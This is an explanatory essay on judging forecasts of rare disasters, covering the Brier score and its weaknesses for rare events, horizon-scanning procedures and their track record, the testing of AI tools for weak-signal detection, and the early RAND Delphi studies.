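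Officials had some grounds for worrying about panic. Corfidi writes that as late as the 1940s, some towns came close to panic over rumours of tornadoes. But officials seem to have judged the harm by impression. One Weather Bureau director in Oklahoma thought that damp storm shelters had killed more people than all the tornadoes in history. Finley's table could not settle the matter, because it records whether tornadoes came but not how people responded to warnings.

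The ban lasted until 1938, and regular public tornado forecasts began only in 1952. A successful forecast at Tinker Air Force Base in Oklahoma changed opinion. A tornado hit the base on 20 March 1948, and five days later two Air Force officers noticed similar weather and correctly forecast another. Nobody could tell from one correct forecast how many false alarms the same method would produce on other days that looked similar. Forecasters needed a long record to learn that, and the ban had delayed it by decades.

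### The Brier score

Finley could only say "favourable" or "unfavourable", and his "favourable" forecasts were more reliable at some times than at others. A tornado followed 6 of his 43 warnings in March, but 8 of his 10 eight-hour warnings in May. Stating probabilities would have let him tell people which warnings he was surer of. In 1950, Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau introduced what is now the usual method of scoring probability forecasts.

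The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives the chance of rain on four days:

| Stated chance of rain | Outcome | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Rain (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | Rain (1) | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 |
| 30% | Dry (0) | (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09 |
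| 20% | Dry (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The average is 0.30 ÷ 4 = 0.075. It rained on half the days, so someone who had said 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The forecaster has removed 70% of that error, which is a common way to express skill. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, gives ten real forecasts that score 0.095, against 0.21 for always stating the base rate of 30%. (His own figures are twice as large, because he added up the gaps for "rain" and for "no rain".)

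Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not improve by saying something they did not believe. His score does this, as *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) proves. If the true chance of an event is *q* and the forecaster says *p*, the score to expect is:

expected score = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. The second part is due to chance, and no forecaster can remove it.

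Brier also checked the calibration of 85 rain forecasts. Rain was more common when the forecaster gave it a higher chance, but his probabilities needed adjusting to match how often it rained. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. A forecaster who gave every district a 1.8% chance of a tornado every day in the spring of 1884 would have been perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts would not have shown where or when a tornado was more likely.

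Finley would have scored much better if he had given probabilities. His yes-or-no forecasts amount to saying 100% or 0%, which gives a Brier score of 0.034, while always saying 0% gets 0.018. If he had said 28% whenever he warned and 0.9% otherwise, he would have scored 0.015 without knowing anything more about the weather. Those two percentages come from hindsight, so 0.015 is the best score he could have achieved with two categories.

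### When the event is very rare

Finley would have beaten the person who always says zero by only 0.003. For rarer events the difference almost disappears:

| True chance of the event | Expected score for stating the true chance | Expected score for always saying zero | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0001 |
| 0.1% | 0.000999 | 0.001000 | 0.000001 |

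The small difference is a problem because luck easily hides it. For events with a 1% chance, the better forecaster's lead grows to about twice the typical variation from luck only after about 1,600 independent questions, when about 16 of the events will have happened. Until the first one happens, the person who always says zero leads with a perfect score.

The Brier score can even rate the more dangerous of two mistakes as the better forecast. In an example from *The problem with the Brier score*, the true chance of an event is 10%, one forecaster says zero and another says 25%. The penalties are 0.1² = 0.01 and 0.15² = 0.0225, so the first forecaster scores better, although anyone who believed him would make no preparations.

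Averaging scores across rare and ordinary events makes it even harder to see who can foresee the rare ones. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives a hypothetical example with 50 questions at even odds and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who foresees every rare event perfectly but has no skill on the other questions scores about 0.125. Another who knows nothing about the rare events but is moderately good at the even-odds questions scores about 0.10. Lower scores are better, so the second forecaster ranks higher, even though the first would be the better choice for warnings of disasters.

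Some forecasters instead use a logarithmic score, based on the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Anyone who gave an event zero probability gets an infinite penalty if it occurs, which discourages forecasts of zero. But forecasters receive no penalty for underestimating the chance of an event until it occurs, and if a few outcomes are recorded wrongly, they can score better by stating less extreme probabilities than they believe.

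### Catastrophes without a track record

Warnings of technological catastrophes are hard to score, partly because there may be no past cases from which to estimate a base rate. A period without a disaster is also less reassuring than it seems. Even if the chance of someone using the genome-building laboratory technique to cause a disaster were 26% every year, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of ten years passing without one.

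Nobody can repeat a rare event to (measure) its probability. A forecaster can check her calibration on other unlikely events, but she needs a great many of them. If she gives 100 independent events a 1% chance each and is exactly right about the odds, there is a 37% chance that none of them will happen. If the true odds are ten times lower, the chance is 90%. So if none of the events happen, she learns little about whether she is exaggerating the danger tenfold.

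Scores from small samples can mislead even when the events are more common. Simulations in *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) show that with few cases, even someone who states the true probabilities can by chance score worse than a forecast that always gives the base rate. According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, it takes around 100 different questions to tell consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. The project that first identified "superforecasters", people with exceptional records on short-range questions, took nine months to do so.

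Today's forecasters cannot learn from their forecasts about the year 2100, because most of them will be dead before anyone knows the answer. Officials have to make decisions long before then. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* concludes that governments should not rely on such numbers, which it regards as speculation presented as measurement. It is right that nobody has shown them to be accurate. But a ministry that refuses to estimate the chance of a disaster still has to decide how much to spend on preventing one, and that decision implies a rough judgement of the odds. If the ministry states a number, others can at least see that judgement and argue with it.

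### Partial remedies

One remedy is to score forecasters on questions that will have answers sooner. For the laboratory technique, these might include how many suppliers screen their orders by 2028, or whether anyone reports an attempted misuse by 2030. The questions have to be relevant to the distant danger, and people who disagree about the danger are well placed to choose them. The American Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or something comparably bad, by 2100. The concerned group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%. The two groups worked together to find questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most.

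It is also possible to check whether a person's forecasts fit together, without waiting for any answers. The chance of a disaster by 2050 cannot be lower than the chance by 2040, and a steady 1% a year has to mean about 9.6% over ten years. Suppose a forecaster gives serious misuse of the technique a 5% chance within ten years. She also says there is a 30% chance that suppliers will not screen orders, and that misuse has a 20% chance if they do not and a 2% chance if they do. Those answers imply:

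(0.3 × 0.20) + (0.7 × 0.02) = 0.074, or 7.4%

If a forecaster's probabilities are inconsistent with each other, at least one of them has to change. Checking for consistency takes little effort and can expose careless thinking, but it cannot show that the corrected probabilities are accurate, because someone who gives every disaster a zero chance is also consistent.

Another remedy, reciprocal scoring, rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say about a question that may never have an answer. If everyone expects the others to try hard to find the truth, the best way to predict their answers is to try hard too. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) tested this on questions that did have answers, randomly assigning people to scoring methods. People rewarded for predicting each other were as accurate as those rewarded for being right about events, and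 both groups did better than a control group. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) proposes using the method for other things that are hard to score, such as which explanations are insightful and which precautions would reduce a risk most.

The experiment is good evidence that reciprocal scoring makes people put in effort. It is weaker evidence that their forecasts of an unprecedented disaster would be accurate, because the method rewards any mistake that the whole group shares. If a biologist privately knows of a reason to put the risk at 20% but expects the rest of her group to say 5%, she scores best by saying 5%. The method therefore works best when people can first share what they know and somebody records the dissenting estimates.

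All these remedies face the objection that people who are good at near questions may not be good at distant ones. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast* describes a review by Luke Muehlhauser that found no good data on long-range forecasters and so could not say whether short-range skill carries over. There are reasons to doubt that it does. A forecaster can do well over two years by assuming that most things will stay the same, whereas a technological catastrophe would break with the past. She can also learn from her mistakes on two-year questions, but not on eighty-year ones.

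The best direct evidence so far comes from a tournament that the institute ran in 2022. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on the first 38 questions to be settled and their estimates of risks by 2100. Accuracy so far therefore gives no reason to side with either the worried or the unworried forecasters. The result does not prove that short-range skill is useless at long range, since nobody knows yet who is right about 2100.

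Those 38 questions were also a poor test of who can foresee a disaster. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. Always predicting that the event would not happen, as Gilbert's imaginary forecaster did with tornadoes, would have done well on them too. The next group of questions closes in 2030, when the institute will be able to compare accuracy over two or three years with accuracy over eight.

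## Finding early signs by horizon scanning

Forecasters can estimate probabilities only for questions someone has thought to ask. Horizon scanning is a way to find those questions, and a scan usually produces a short list of issues for others to forecast, monitor or plan for.

In an exploratory scan, people look for anything new in a broad field. In an issue-centred scan, they look for more evidence that an issue they have already chosen is growing or fading. An exploratory scanner might come across the paper on building microbial genomes while reading widely in biology. Once the technique was on a list, an issue-centred scanner would follow the price of synthetic DNA, the number of laboratories buying it and reports of accidents. Issue-centred scans are easier to run because people know what to look for, but they rarely find a danger that nobody has listed.

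### How a scan works

The annual conservation scan has become a model for scans in other fields. Its first list, in 2009, included microplastics. *A horizon scan of global conservation issues for 2014*, the fifth in the series, presents 15 issues that its panel considered "insufficiently known by the conservation community". Each scan takes about 25 experts several months.

The organisers of a scan have to decide what question to ask, which region to cover, how far ahead to look and who will use the results. Wintle and colleagues, in their survey of scanning methods, suggest running a trial search at this stage. The US Forest Service ran one for a scan of "natural resources and the environment", found the topic too broad and narrowed it to forests.

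The participants then gather signals by reading papers, reports and websites, going to conferences and asking colleagues. Each participant emails short summaries of two to five candidate issues to a facilitator, who circulates them without the senders' names. A group of 25 therefore supplies between 50 and 125 summaries. Some organisers ask many more people. For a scan of Antarctic research, scientists submitted about 1,000 questions, mostly online, and 75 representatives cut them to 80 at a workshop. Asking more people helps because a list compiled by hand reflects what its compilers happen to read and whom they know.

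Candidates also have to be of similar breadth, or the scores mean little. A broad topic tends to score higher because it contains many narrower ones, but it is usually already well known and too vague to inform decisions. Wintle, Boehm and colleagues (2017), in *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, dealt with this by sending participants one subject framed at five levels of detail. "Dual-use research" (research that could be used for good or harm) was too broad, a single symposium on whether to suspend one type of it was too narrow, and changes in the regulation of that type were about right.

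The facilitator merges duplicates and sends the whole list back. Everyone scores every issue anonymously for its suitability, which combines novelty, plausibility and potential impact. In the bioengineering scan the scores ran from 1 to 1,000. Some people give high marks to everything and others hardly use the top of the scale, so the organisers converted each mark into a Z score:

Z score = (mark − that person's average mark) ÷ standard deviation of that person's marks

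The standard deviation measures how widely a person's marks vary. A mark of 700 from someone who averages 500, with a standard deviation of 100, becomes a Z score of +2. If that person averaged 650 instead, the mark would become +0.5. The organisers then average the Z scores for each issue.

When participants give each issue a single score for three qualities, nobody can tell from the scores whether they thought a dropped issue was unlikely, unimportant or already familiar. The organisers of a later bioengineering scan considered asking for separate scores but decided that this would burden participants for little gain.

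The short list contains about twice as many issues as the final list will. Each participant investigates about five of them, looking for evidence for and against. The facilitator avoids assigning people issues they proposed or subjects they specialize in. Non-specialists have fewer preconceptions, and the specialists will be at the workshop to contribute what they know.

At the workshop, the group discusses the short-listed issues one by one, still without knowing who proposed them. Participants ask whether each issue is new or an old one under another name. According to Wintle and colleagues, panels drift towards issues that are important but well known, so the chair has to be strict. It also helps to ask all participants beforehand whether they have heard of each issue. After the discussion, participants score the issues privately a second time. Members of the group redraft the top 15,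 and the journal *Trends in Ecology & Evolution* publishes them.

Conservation horizon scans take their anonymity and repeated scoring from the Delphi method. Delphi panels originally made numerical forecasts, but participants in these scans only choose which issues deserve attention.

### How far the scorers agree

An average score can hide sharp disagreement. A common check is Kendall's *W*, a measure of agreement named after the British statistician Maurice Kendall. It runs from 0, when the rankings have nothing in common overall, to 1, when everyone gives the same ranking. Suppose that three people rank four issues, with 1 as the best:

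| | Issue A | Issue B | Issue C | Issue D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Scorer 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Scorer 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 10 |

The average total is 7.5. If the scorers' preferences cancelled out completely, every issue would have that total. The actual totals differ from it by this much, after squaring:

(4 − 7.5)² + (6 − 7.5)² + (10 − 7.5)² + (10 − 7.5)² = 27

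Had all three people given the same ranking, the totals would have been 3, 6, 9 and 12, and the same sum would have come to 45. *W* is the actual figure divided by the largest possible one:

*W* = 27 ÷ 45 = 0.6

The general formula for *m* scorers and *n* issues without ties is *W* = 12*S* ÷ (*m*²(*n*³ − *n*)), where *S* is the sum of squared differences.

Scorers who rank at random usually get a *W* above 0, because some totals differ by luck. Their *W* averages 1 ÷ *m*, which is 0.33 for three scorers, so the 0.6 in the example is closer to chance than it looks.

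In the first round of the 2017 bioengineering scan, agreement between scorers, measured by *W*, was 0.150. Wintle and colleagues compared 210 pairs of scorers, which corresponds to 21 people, and random rankings by that many people would give a *W* of about 0.05. They call the agreement "substantial", and the chance of getting it by luck was less than one in a quadrillion. But that probability shows only that there was some agreement. Most pairs of experts agreed very little about which issues belonged on the list. The correlation between two people's rankings, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, had a median of 0.112 and never exceeded 0.463.

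Averaging the 21 panel members' scores makes the ranking somewhat more reliable. A standard formula for the reliability of averages gives an estimated correlation of about 0.7 between this ranking and one from a hypothetical second panel of 21 similar people. That is good enough to separate strong candidates from weak ones, but not to separate the 20th issue from the 21st. The organisers found little difference between the scores of the final 20 issues and sensibly published them without ranks.

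A high *W* would not have made the list accurate either, because twenty-five people who read the same journals may agree closely and all overlook the same thing.

### Two scans of bioengineering

The same procedure has been tried twice on an emerging technology. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020) reported a second scan, three years after the 2017 one, with a larger and more international panel.

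| | Conservation, each year | Bioengineering, 2017 | Bioengineering, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 25 | 27, from Britain and the United States | 38, from six continents |
| Candidate issues | 2 to 5 from each person | 70 | 83 |
| Short list | About 30 | 34 | 41 |
| Final list | 15 | 20 | 20 |

The 2017 list included human genome editing, the use of engineered yeast to make illegal drugs, and tampering with the digital DNA sequences that automated laboratories turn into organisms. It also included new ways to limit gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. Medicine dominated the list, although more participants worked on food, farming and the environment than on medicine.

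The 2020 list was substantially different. Its issues included laboratories that run experiments for remote customers without asking what they are for, police use of DNA databases, malicious use of drugs that act on the brain, and pigs with organs suitable for human patients. Kemp and colleagues attribute the change to new research, a broader definition of bioengineering, and a panel in which half the members were new, but nobody can say how much each contributed. Each list therefore partly reflects who was invited to the panel.

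To make the panel less cautious, the organisers of the 2020 scan secretly asked two people to propose speculative issues and two others to argue against the prevailing view at the workshop. Six of the first pair's nine proposals reached the short list, and four of those six reached the final 20 in the second round. This was a much better rate than the average participant's, but the numbers are far too small to show that the role made the difference, and the organisers may simply have picked imaginative people.

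Discussion changed the ranking substantially. Eleven of the final 20 issues, including four of the top five, had been outside the top 20 in the first round. Kemp and colleagues take this as a sign that deliberation was effective, but the new ranking was not necessarily better. A random draw of 20 from the 41 short-listed issues would have included about ten from outside the original top 20. Among the short-listed issues, therefore, the first scores barely predicted which would survive. Some of the change may have come from a change of scorers, because 13 of the 38 participants, including those from Peru, Zambia and Malaysia, could not attend the workshop.

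The procedure also selected only weakly for novelty. On average, 69% of participants had already heard of each issue on the final list, compared with about 71% for the short list. But the participants were specialists, so an issue familiar to them could still be new to a minister.

By 2020, several issues on the 2017 list had developed. In late 2018, the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of two girls with edited genomes (Kemp and colleagues misdate this to 2019). Researchers reported in 2018 that altering how plants process the by-products of photosynthesis raised their growth in the field by about 20%. Covid-19 vaccine developers adapted methods they had built for other diseases, as the panel had hoped when it listed reusable "platform technologies" for pandemics.

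These cases are encouraging but do not establish a success rate. Many members of the 2020 panel had taken part in the earlier scan, and they chose which developments to report. Genome editing was also already known in 2017, since scientists had used it to repair a mutation in human embryos. The scan mainly drew attention to its social consequences.

Timing is even harder to predict. The 2020 panel placed replacement organs from pigs among the issues that would become important in ten years or more. In January 2022, surgeons in Maryland transplanted a gene-edited pig heart into a patient, who lived for about two months. One operation does not provide a regular supply of organs, so the panel may still be right about when the issue will become important to society, but its categories were too loosely defined to test this.

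### Scanning by governments

Many governments and international bodies now scan for new technologies. The OECD's guide *Building capacity in technology horizon scanning* (2026) draws on 129 international exercises from 2020 to 2025. As part of the guide's preparation, the German research institute Fraunhofer ISI synthesised 64 publicly available scans in its *Scan of scans* project.

The OECD's guide lists advanced materials, quantum technologies and bioengineering as key technologies. Such headings help a government to divide up the work, but the organisers of the bioengineering scans would have rejected them as too broad. The guide also reports difficulty in interpreting early signals and calls for robust standards. Researchers could at least compare the 129 exercises to find issues that several separate panels had picked, although this repetition would be weaker evidence if the panels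 had been reading each other's reports.

A list treats issues one at a time, but serious harm often comes from several things going wrong together. Polchar's *Using foresight to anticipate emerging critical risks*, published by the OECD in 2025, describes a method that tries to deal with this. It starts with a scan that draws on patents, generative AI and forecasts from large groups of people, as well as more usual sources. Analysts then study how the risks might develop and affect each other.

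One tool is a futures wheel. For the laboratory technique, a group would write "cheap kits for building microbes" in the centre. Around it they would write direct consequences, such as faster vaccine work and more untrained users, and outside those the effects of those consequences, such as higher insurance costs for laboratories. In a cross-impact analysis, they would ask how each event changes the chance of the others. For example, a serious accident might make licensing more likely, and licensing might make another accident less likely. Polchar's method then places the risks in several imagined "Risk-Worlds" to see how they might look under different conditions.

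This is a reasonable way to find links that a list leaves out. Its usefulness depends on whether the group knows enough to draw the right links, and a neat diagram can make guesses look like knowledge. Polchar proposes it as a way to broaden the range of possibilities, so it should not be judged by how well it predicts which risk will arrive.

The British government has had some practical difficulties with horizon scanning. In 2013, the Day Review of scanning across government recommended looking beyond the life of a parliament, choosing specific subjects, using outside expertise and writing shorter reports for senior officials. It also recommended that the people who would use a scan champion it. Wintle and colleagues say that departments coordinated more afterwards, but that it is unclear how many of the recommendations officials carried out. One British group meets regularly to discuss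 infections that might pass between animals and people. Its work is closer to issue-centred scanning, and its members represent the agencies that would have to respond.

Singapore built a more permanent system. By the late 2010s, its Centre for Strategic Futures worked with a Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning office. Employees sorted incoming material, while software looked for themes in the material and classified the opinions it expressed as positive, negative or neutral. The government also combined scanning with scenarios. A permanent staff can follow a weak signal for years, unlike a panel that disbands after its workshop.

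### Automated scanning

Nobody can read everything that scientists, companies and officials publish. *Horizon Scans can be accelerated using novel information retrieval and artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the particular difficulty of scanning "grey literature", meaning reports and other documents outside ordinary academic publishing. Early signals often appear there, but the volume is enormous. The paper also describes open-source tools in development to help with every stage of a scan.

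In a typical automated scan, software collects news, papers, patents and social media posts by searching for keywords or following links from chosen websites. Another program removes material that looks irrelevant and groups the rest. People then check what remains, discard rumours and decide what to study further.

Australia's government has used the International Biosecurity Intelligence System to look for signs of animal and plant diseases since 2006. The system searches for general words such as "outbreak" and "dead" as well as the names of particular diseases. Registered users promote useful articles and demote junk, and the system keeps the junk to train its filter. It once picked up a report of oyster herpes virus at a British farm that had bought used equipment from an infected farm in France. Further research showed that businesses closed by the disease were selling their equipment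 abroad, and Australia began to decontaminate all used aquaculture equipment on arrival.

Officials already knew about oyster herpes virus and what it could do before the news report led to a rule change. Software is most helpful in this kind of issue-centred scan, where people know which danger to look for and need to find out where it has appeared.

A search query is harder to write for something nobody has described. Horizon scanners try to get round this by looking for patterns in how scientists write and cite one another. Excited language about an idea may mean that it is new, while growing use of abbreviations suggests that researchers have begun to treat it as established. *Horizon Scanning in Tissue Engineering Using Citation Network Analysis* instead uses citation links to find clusters of related papers. A young, fast-growing cluster may be a new line of research. The article argues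 that most medical horizon scans lack objectivity because they rely on experts' opinions. Citation counts are more consistent than opinions, but they take time to build up and can reflect fashion as much as importance.

Automated methods can use only the material available to them. Events may happen weeks before anyone writes about them online. Companies keep commercial results private, governments keep some reports secret, and many papers are behind paywalls. Human scanners, though, can hear about unpublished work at a conference. Keyword searches can also miss early signs because a problem often gets its accepted name late. Someone who searched only for "microplastics" would probably miss the 1972 report from the Sargasso Sea.

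Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, make scanning less dependent on exact words. They can recognise when two reports describe the same thing in different terms, summarise both, and work across languages. Foresight specialists have adopted them quickly. The OECD's *AI in Strategic Foresight*, produced with the World Economic Forum, surveyed 167 practitioners. According to the World Economic Forum's *What AI’s role in strategic foresight tells us about the future of thinking* (2025), between 60% and 69% of them used AI for early research such as scanning and grouping signals. They mainly valued the time it saved, and many worried about the quality of its output. The survey is good evidence that practitioners use AI, but the time they save doesn't show that they find better signals.

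A more direct test gave poor results. *BackTrend* (2026) evaluated seven AI systems on finding weak signals in science, and the best of them recovered few. Its main measure, called F1, combines two things: how many of a system's suggestions are right, and how many of the true signals it finds. Suppose there are 10 true signals and a system makes 20 suggestions, only one of which is right. It has been right 5% of the time and has found 10% of the signals, so:

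F1 = 2 × 0.05 × 0.10 ÷ (0.05 + 0.10) = 0.067, or 6.7%

The seven systems scored between 3.0% and 7.1% on individual signals, and between 4.4% and 10.1% on whole sets of signals. No system exceeded 18.5% on any measure. All seven were better at finding emerging problems than emerging solutions. Neither systems that could look up documents nor agents designed for long research tasks consistently beat ordinary language models.

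These scores do not prove that people would do better, since the task may be very hard for anyone. The top performer, DeepSeek-R1-0528, also dates from May 2025, and AI has improved considerably since then. But the results are a good reason not to let a model choose the final list by itself. Tests on past signals can also overstate a model's foresight, because the model may have learned from its training text which ideas later succeeded.

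For now, it makes most sense for software to search widely and for people to search where software cannot, then check the signals and choose among them. The organisers should also look at a sample of what the software discarded, because the experts who score the signals would otherwise never see it.

### How accurate the scans have been

The best evidence on accuracy comes from Sutherland and colleagues, who reviewed the 2009 conservation list ten years later. For each of the 15 topics, they summarized what had happened, counted mentions in scientific articles and news stories before and after 2009, and scored the change in importance using a Delphi-style process. Five topics had become widely important, including microplastics, synthetic meat and the use of mobile phones and similar devices to collect environmental data. Six had developed moderately, three had not emerged, and one had had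 little effect.

The topics were also little known, which made them worth listing. In a 2010 survey, 77% of respondents had not heard of microplastics, 54% had not heard of synthetic meat and 31% had not heard of mobile sensing. (These percentages match 10, 7 and 4 people out of 13, although the survey covered 12 organisations.) When researchers repeated the survey in 2018, awareness of all 15 topics had risen. Organisations had increased their work most on microplastics and mobile sensing.

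A third of the topics clearly grew, and nearly three-quarters developed at least moderately, which seems a good result for little-known issues. Reading half a page about something that never happens takes little time, so scanners can accept many more false leads than a weather service that tells ships to stay in port.

These measures have weaknesses. Articles and news stories record attention rather than effects on wildlife. The scan may have added to that attention, although it can hardly explain the worldwide interest in synthetic meat. The scanners also judged their own work without having defined success beforehand. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, whose researchers have helped to run several scans, tends to limit its numerical judgements to when an issue may emerge and how much priority to give to research on it. Nobody can calculate a Brier score without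 a stated probability for a checkable event.

The larger problem is that only half of the table that Finley used for his tornadoes is available:

| | Became widely important by 2019 | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| On the 2009 list | 5 | 10 |
| Not on the 2009 list | Unknown | Unknown |

The panel caught half of the issues that became important in conservation during those ten years if it missed five equally important ones, but only a tenth if it missed 45. The review is consistent with either case because it followed only the topics on the list. Wintle and colleagues acknowledge that research on missed issues is still needed. Kemp and colleagues cite a higher success rate from a review of a long-running Delphi exercise, in which experts were right about 14 of 18 developments in health, but that figure also doesn't count the developments they missed.

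Counting the issues that the scans missed would be possible but awkward. An independent group could list the issues that became important between 2009 and 2019 without looking at the scans, then see which ones the scanners had named beforehand. It should check every annual list, since an issue missed in 2009 might have appeared in 2011. The group would also have to decide what counts as one issue and how close a match has to be, much as Hazen had to decide how to treat tornadoes just outside a district.

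*A 2026 horizon scan for biodiversity conservation in South Africa* reports that an earlier scan in 2020 identified the risk of diseases passing from animals to people before the Covid-19 pandemic. But the panel did not consider how a pandemic might affect conservation, which was what conservationists most needed to prepare for, so the scan would count as only a partial success.

Horizon scans miss some risks because of their selection rules. The 2017 bioengineering panel left out extreme risks from small groups with malicious intent because specialists already knew about them well. It left out other subjects, such as xenobiology (the design of organisms with unfamiliar chemistry), because they seemed too improbable, difficult or distant. Xenobiology includes mirror life, about which scientists issued a prominent warning in 2024. Wintle and colleagues said that the issues they excluded were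 not necessarily less important and that a separate process could deal with distant ones. It is therefore a mistake to use a horizon scan as a list of the greatest dangers.

It is also unknown whether the structured procedure works better than an informal list. Two or three well-read conservationists might have named microplastics and synthetic meat in 2009. The procedure has plausible advantages, since it draws on more people and keeps the most senior person from dominating. But Wintle and colleagues say that nobody has tested how effective scanning is at informing policy and research, and the ten-year review had no informal list for comparison.

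A fair test of horizon scanning would be simple to set up but would take ten years. One group would run a full scan, while similar experts would each list 15 issues in an afternoon. The lists would stay sealed for the ten years, and then judges who did not know where each issue came from would score them all. Part of the test could begin sooner, because the 2020 bioengineering organisers published their anonymised score sheets. Researchers could use these to check whether the 20 chosen issues have developed further than the ones the panel discarded.

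## Collecting and combining expert judgements

After a scan has produced a list of issues, somebody has to judge how likely each one is and when it might arrive. Where there is no long record of similar cases, that judgement usually comes from experts. Relying on a single expert is risky because equally qualified people often give very different answers. In a committee, the person who talks most tends to sway the rest, whether or not that person knows the most, and people dislike abandoning an opinion in front of their colleagues.

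### The first Delphi experiments

RAND looked for a way to pool opinions without these distortions. *The Delphi Method* (Gordon, 2016) describes a lesser-known RAND project that combined the tips of horse-racing forecasters. RAND used these tips because newspapers printed them every day and they could be checked against the race results within 24 hours.

In 1953 the mathematician Olaf Helmer and his colleague Norman Dalkey added repeated questioning. They asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to reduce American arms production by a set amount. (heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs* describes the question more loosely, as how many it would take to destroy the country.) The experts were four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer. Their first answers ranged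 from 50 to 5,000 bombs. After further rounds the range narrowed to between 167 and 360, but nobody could check whether it contained the right number.

Dalkey and Helmer (1963), in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, say they wanted the most reliable consensus a group of experts could give. Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, explains the method's three features as remedies for the faults of committees. Anonymous answers reduce the influence of dominant people. Organisers control the feedback between rounds, which keeps out irrelevant talk. The group's answer is a statistic, usually the median, so nobody has to give in for the sake of agreement.

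### The 1964 study, round by round

The Delphi method became famous through Gordon and Helmer's *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964), which looked 50 years ahead. They set up six panels, on scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and weapons. Of about 150 people they approached, 82 answered at least one questionnaire, and 42 of those worked for RAND or advised it. Each panel received four questionnaires, about two months apart.

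In the first round, the science panel named inventions that were both urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. The organisers reduced the answers to 49 items.

In the second round, each panel member gave the chance that each item would arrive in each of several periods. The organisers used these answers to work out the year by which each member thought the item had a 50% chance of existing. The median year for reliable weather forecasts was 1975. A quarter of the panel expected them before 1972 and a quarter after 1988.

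The organisers then told the panel that it broadly agreed on ten items, and invited objections. They chose 17 of the other 39 to examine further, summarised the panel's opinions on them, and asked people whose estimated dates were unusual to give their reasons.

The fourth questionnaire gave the majority's view and the minority's reasons, and asked for a new estimate. Some members doubted that anyone would correct hereditary defects by 2000, because doctors would have to treat an embryo they could not reach. Others thought that drugs to change personality would take 50 years, because research had barely begun and the public would be hostile. The table gives the median year for these two items and the range containing the middle half of the answers.

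| | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of personality-changing drugs | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

Across all the repeated questions, the final range of answers was typically five-eighths as wide as the original one. Some of this narrowing came not from persuasion but from people joining and leaving the panels and from the organisers rewording many questions. When asked when machines would show significant intelligence, at least a quarter of the automation panel answered "never". The organisers then asked about a machine that could understand a standard IQ test and score above 150, and the middle half of the answers eventually fell between 1984 and 2000. The experts may have agreed more because the new wording led them to interpret the question in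 the same way.

The panels were less precise about more distant events. On average, the middle half of their answers spanned about as many years as remained until the expected date. For an event expected in 2000, then 36 years away, that span would run from about 1988 to 2024.

One panel member objected that publishing a forecast can change what happens. Gordon and Helmer replied that a forecaster can look for a number that would still be right after publication. Suppose the laboratory technique has a 10% chance of serious misuse if nobody publishes a forecast, and every percentage point in a published forecast prompts precautions that lower the chance by half a point. A published forecast of *x* then leads to a true chance of 0.10 − 0.5*x*. The two match when

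*x* = 0.10 − 0.5*x*, so *x* = 0.067, or 6.7%

The algebra is easy, but a forecaster would need to know how strongly people will react, and she rarely does.

### How the 1964 forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Median date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Simple, effective contraception such as a pill | 1970 | The pill had been on sale in the United States since 1960 |
| Power from controlled nuclear fusion | 1986 | No commercial power station yet |
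| Control of regional weather at an acceptable cost | 1990 | Not achieved |
| General immunisation against bacteria and viruses | 1994 | Not achieved |
| Correction of some hereditary defects by altering genes | 2000 | Doctors reported an early success with gene therapy in 2000 |

Gordon later listed the forecasts he considered successes, including organ transplants, automatic translation and central data banks, and those he considered failures, including fusion, weather control and a landing on Mars. He calls the review cursory, and it mostly records whether a development has happened, not whether it happened on time. Gordon and Helmer's picture of 1984 included a permanent base on the Moon and machine translation helping people communicate across the world, which took decades longer.

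The population panel expected 5.1 billion people in 2000, but there were about 6.1 billion. Its members knew that their figure was lower than the past trend implied. A simple projection of 2% growth a year, roughly the rate at the time, would have given about 6.4 billion, which is closer than the panel's forecast.

The panel's median date for controlling gravity was 2063, although at least a quarter of the answers were "never". Gordon and Helmer gave lifting enemy troops off the ground as an example of a possible military use. RAND's own retrospective, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020), wrongly attributes both the prediction and the military use to one panelist.

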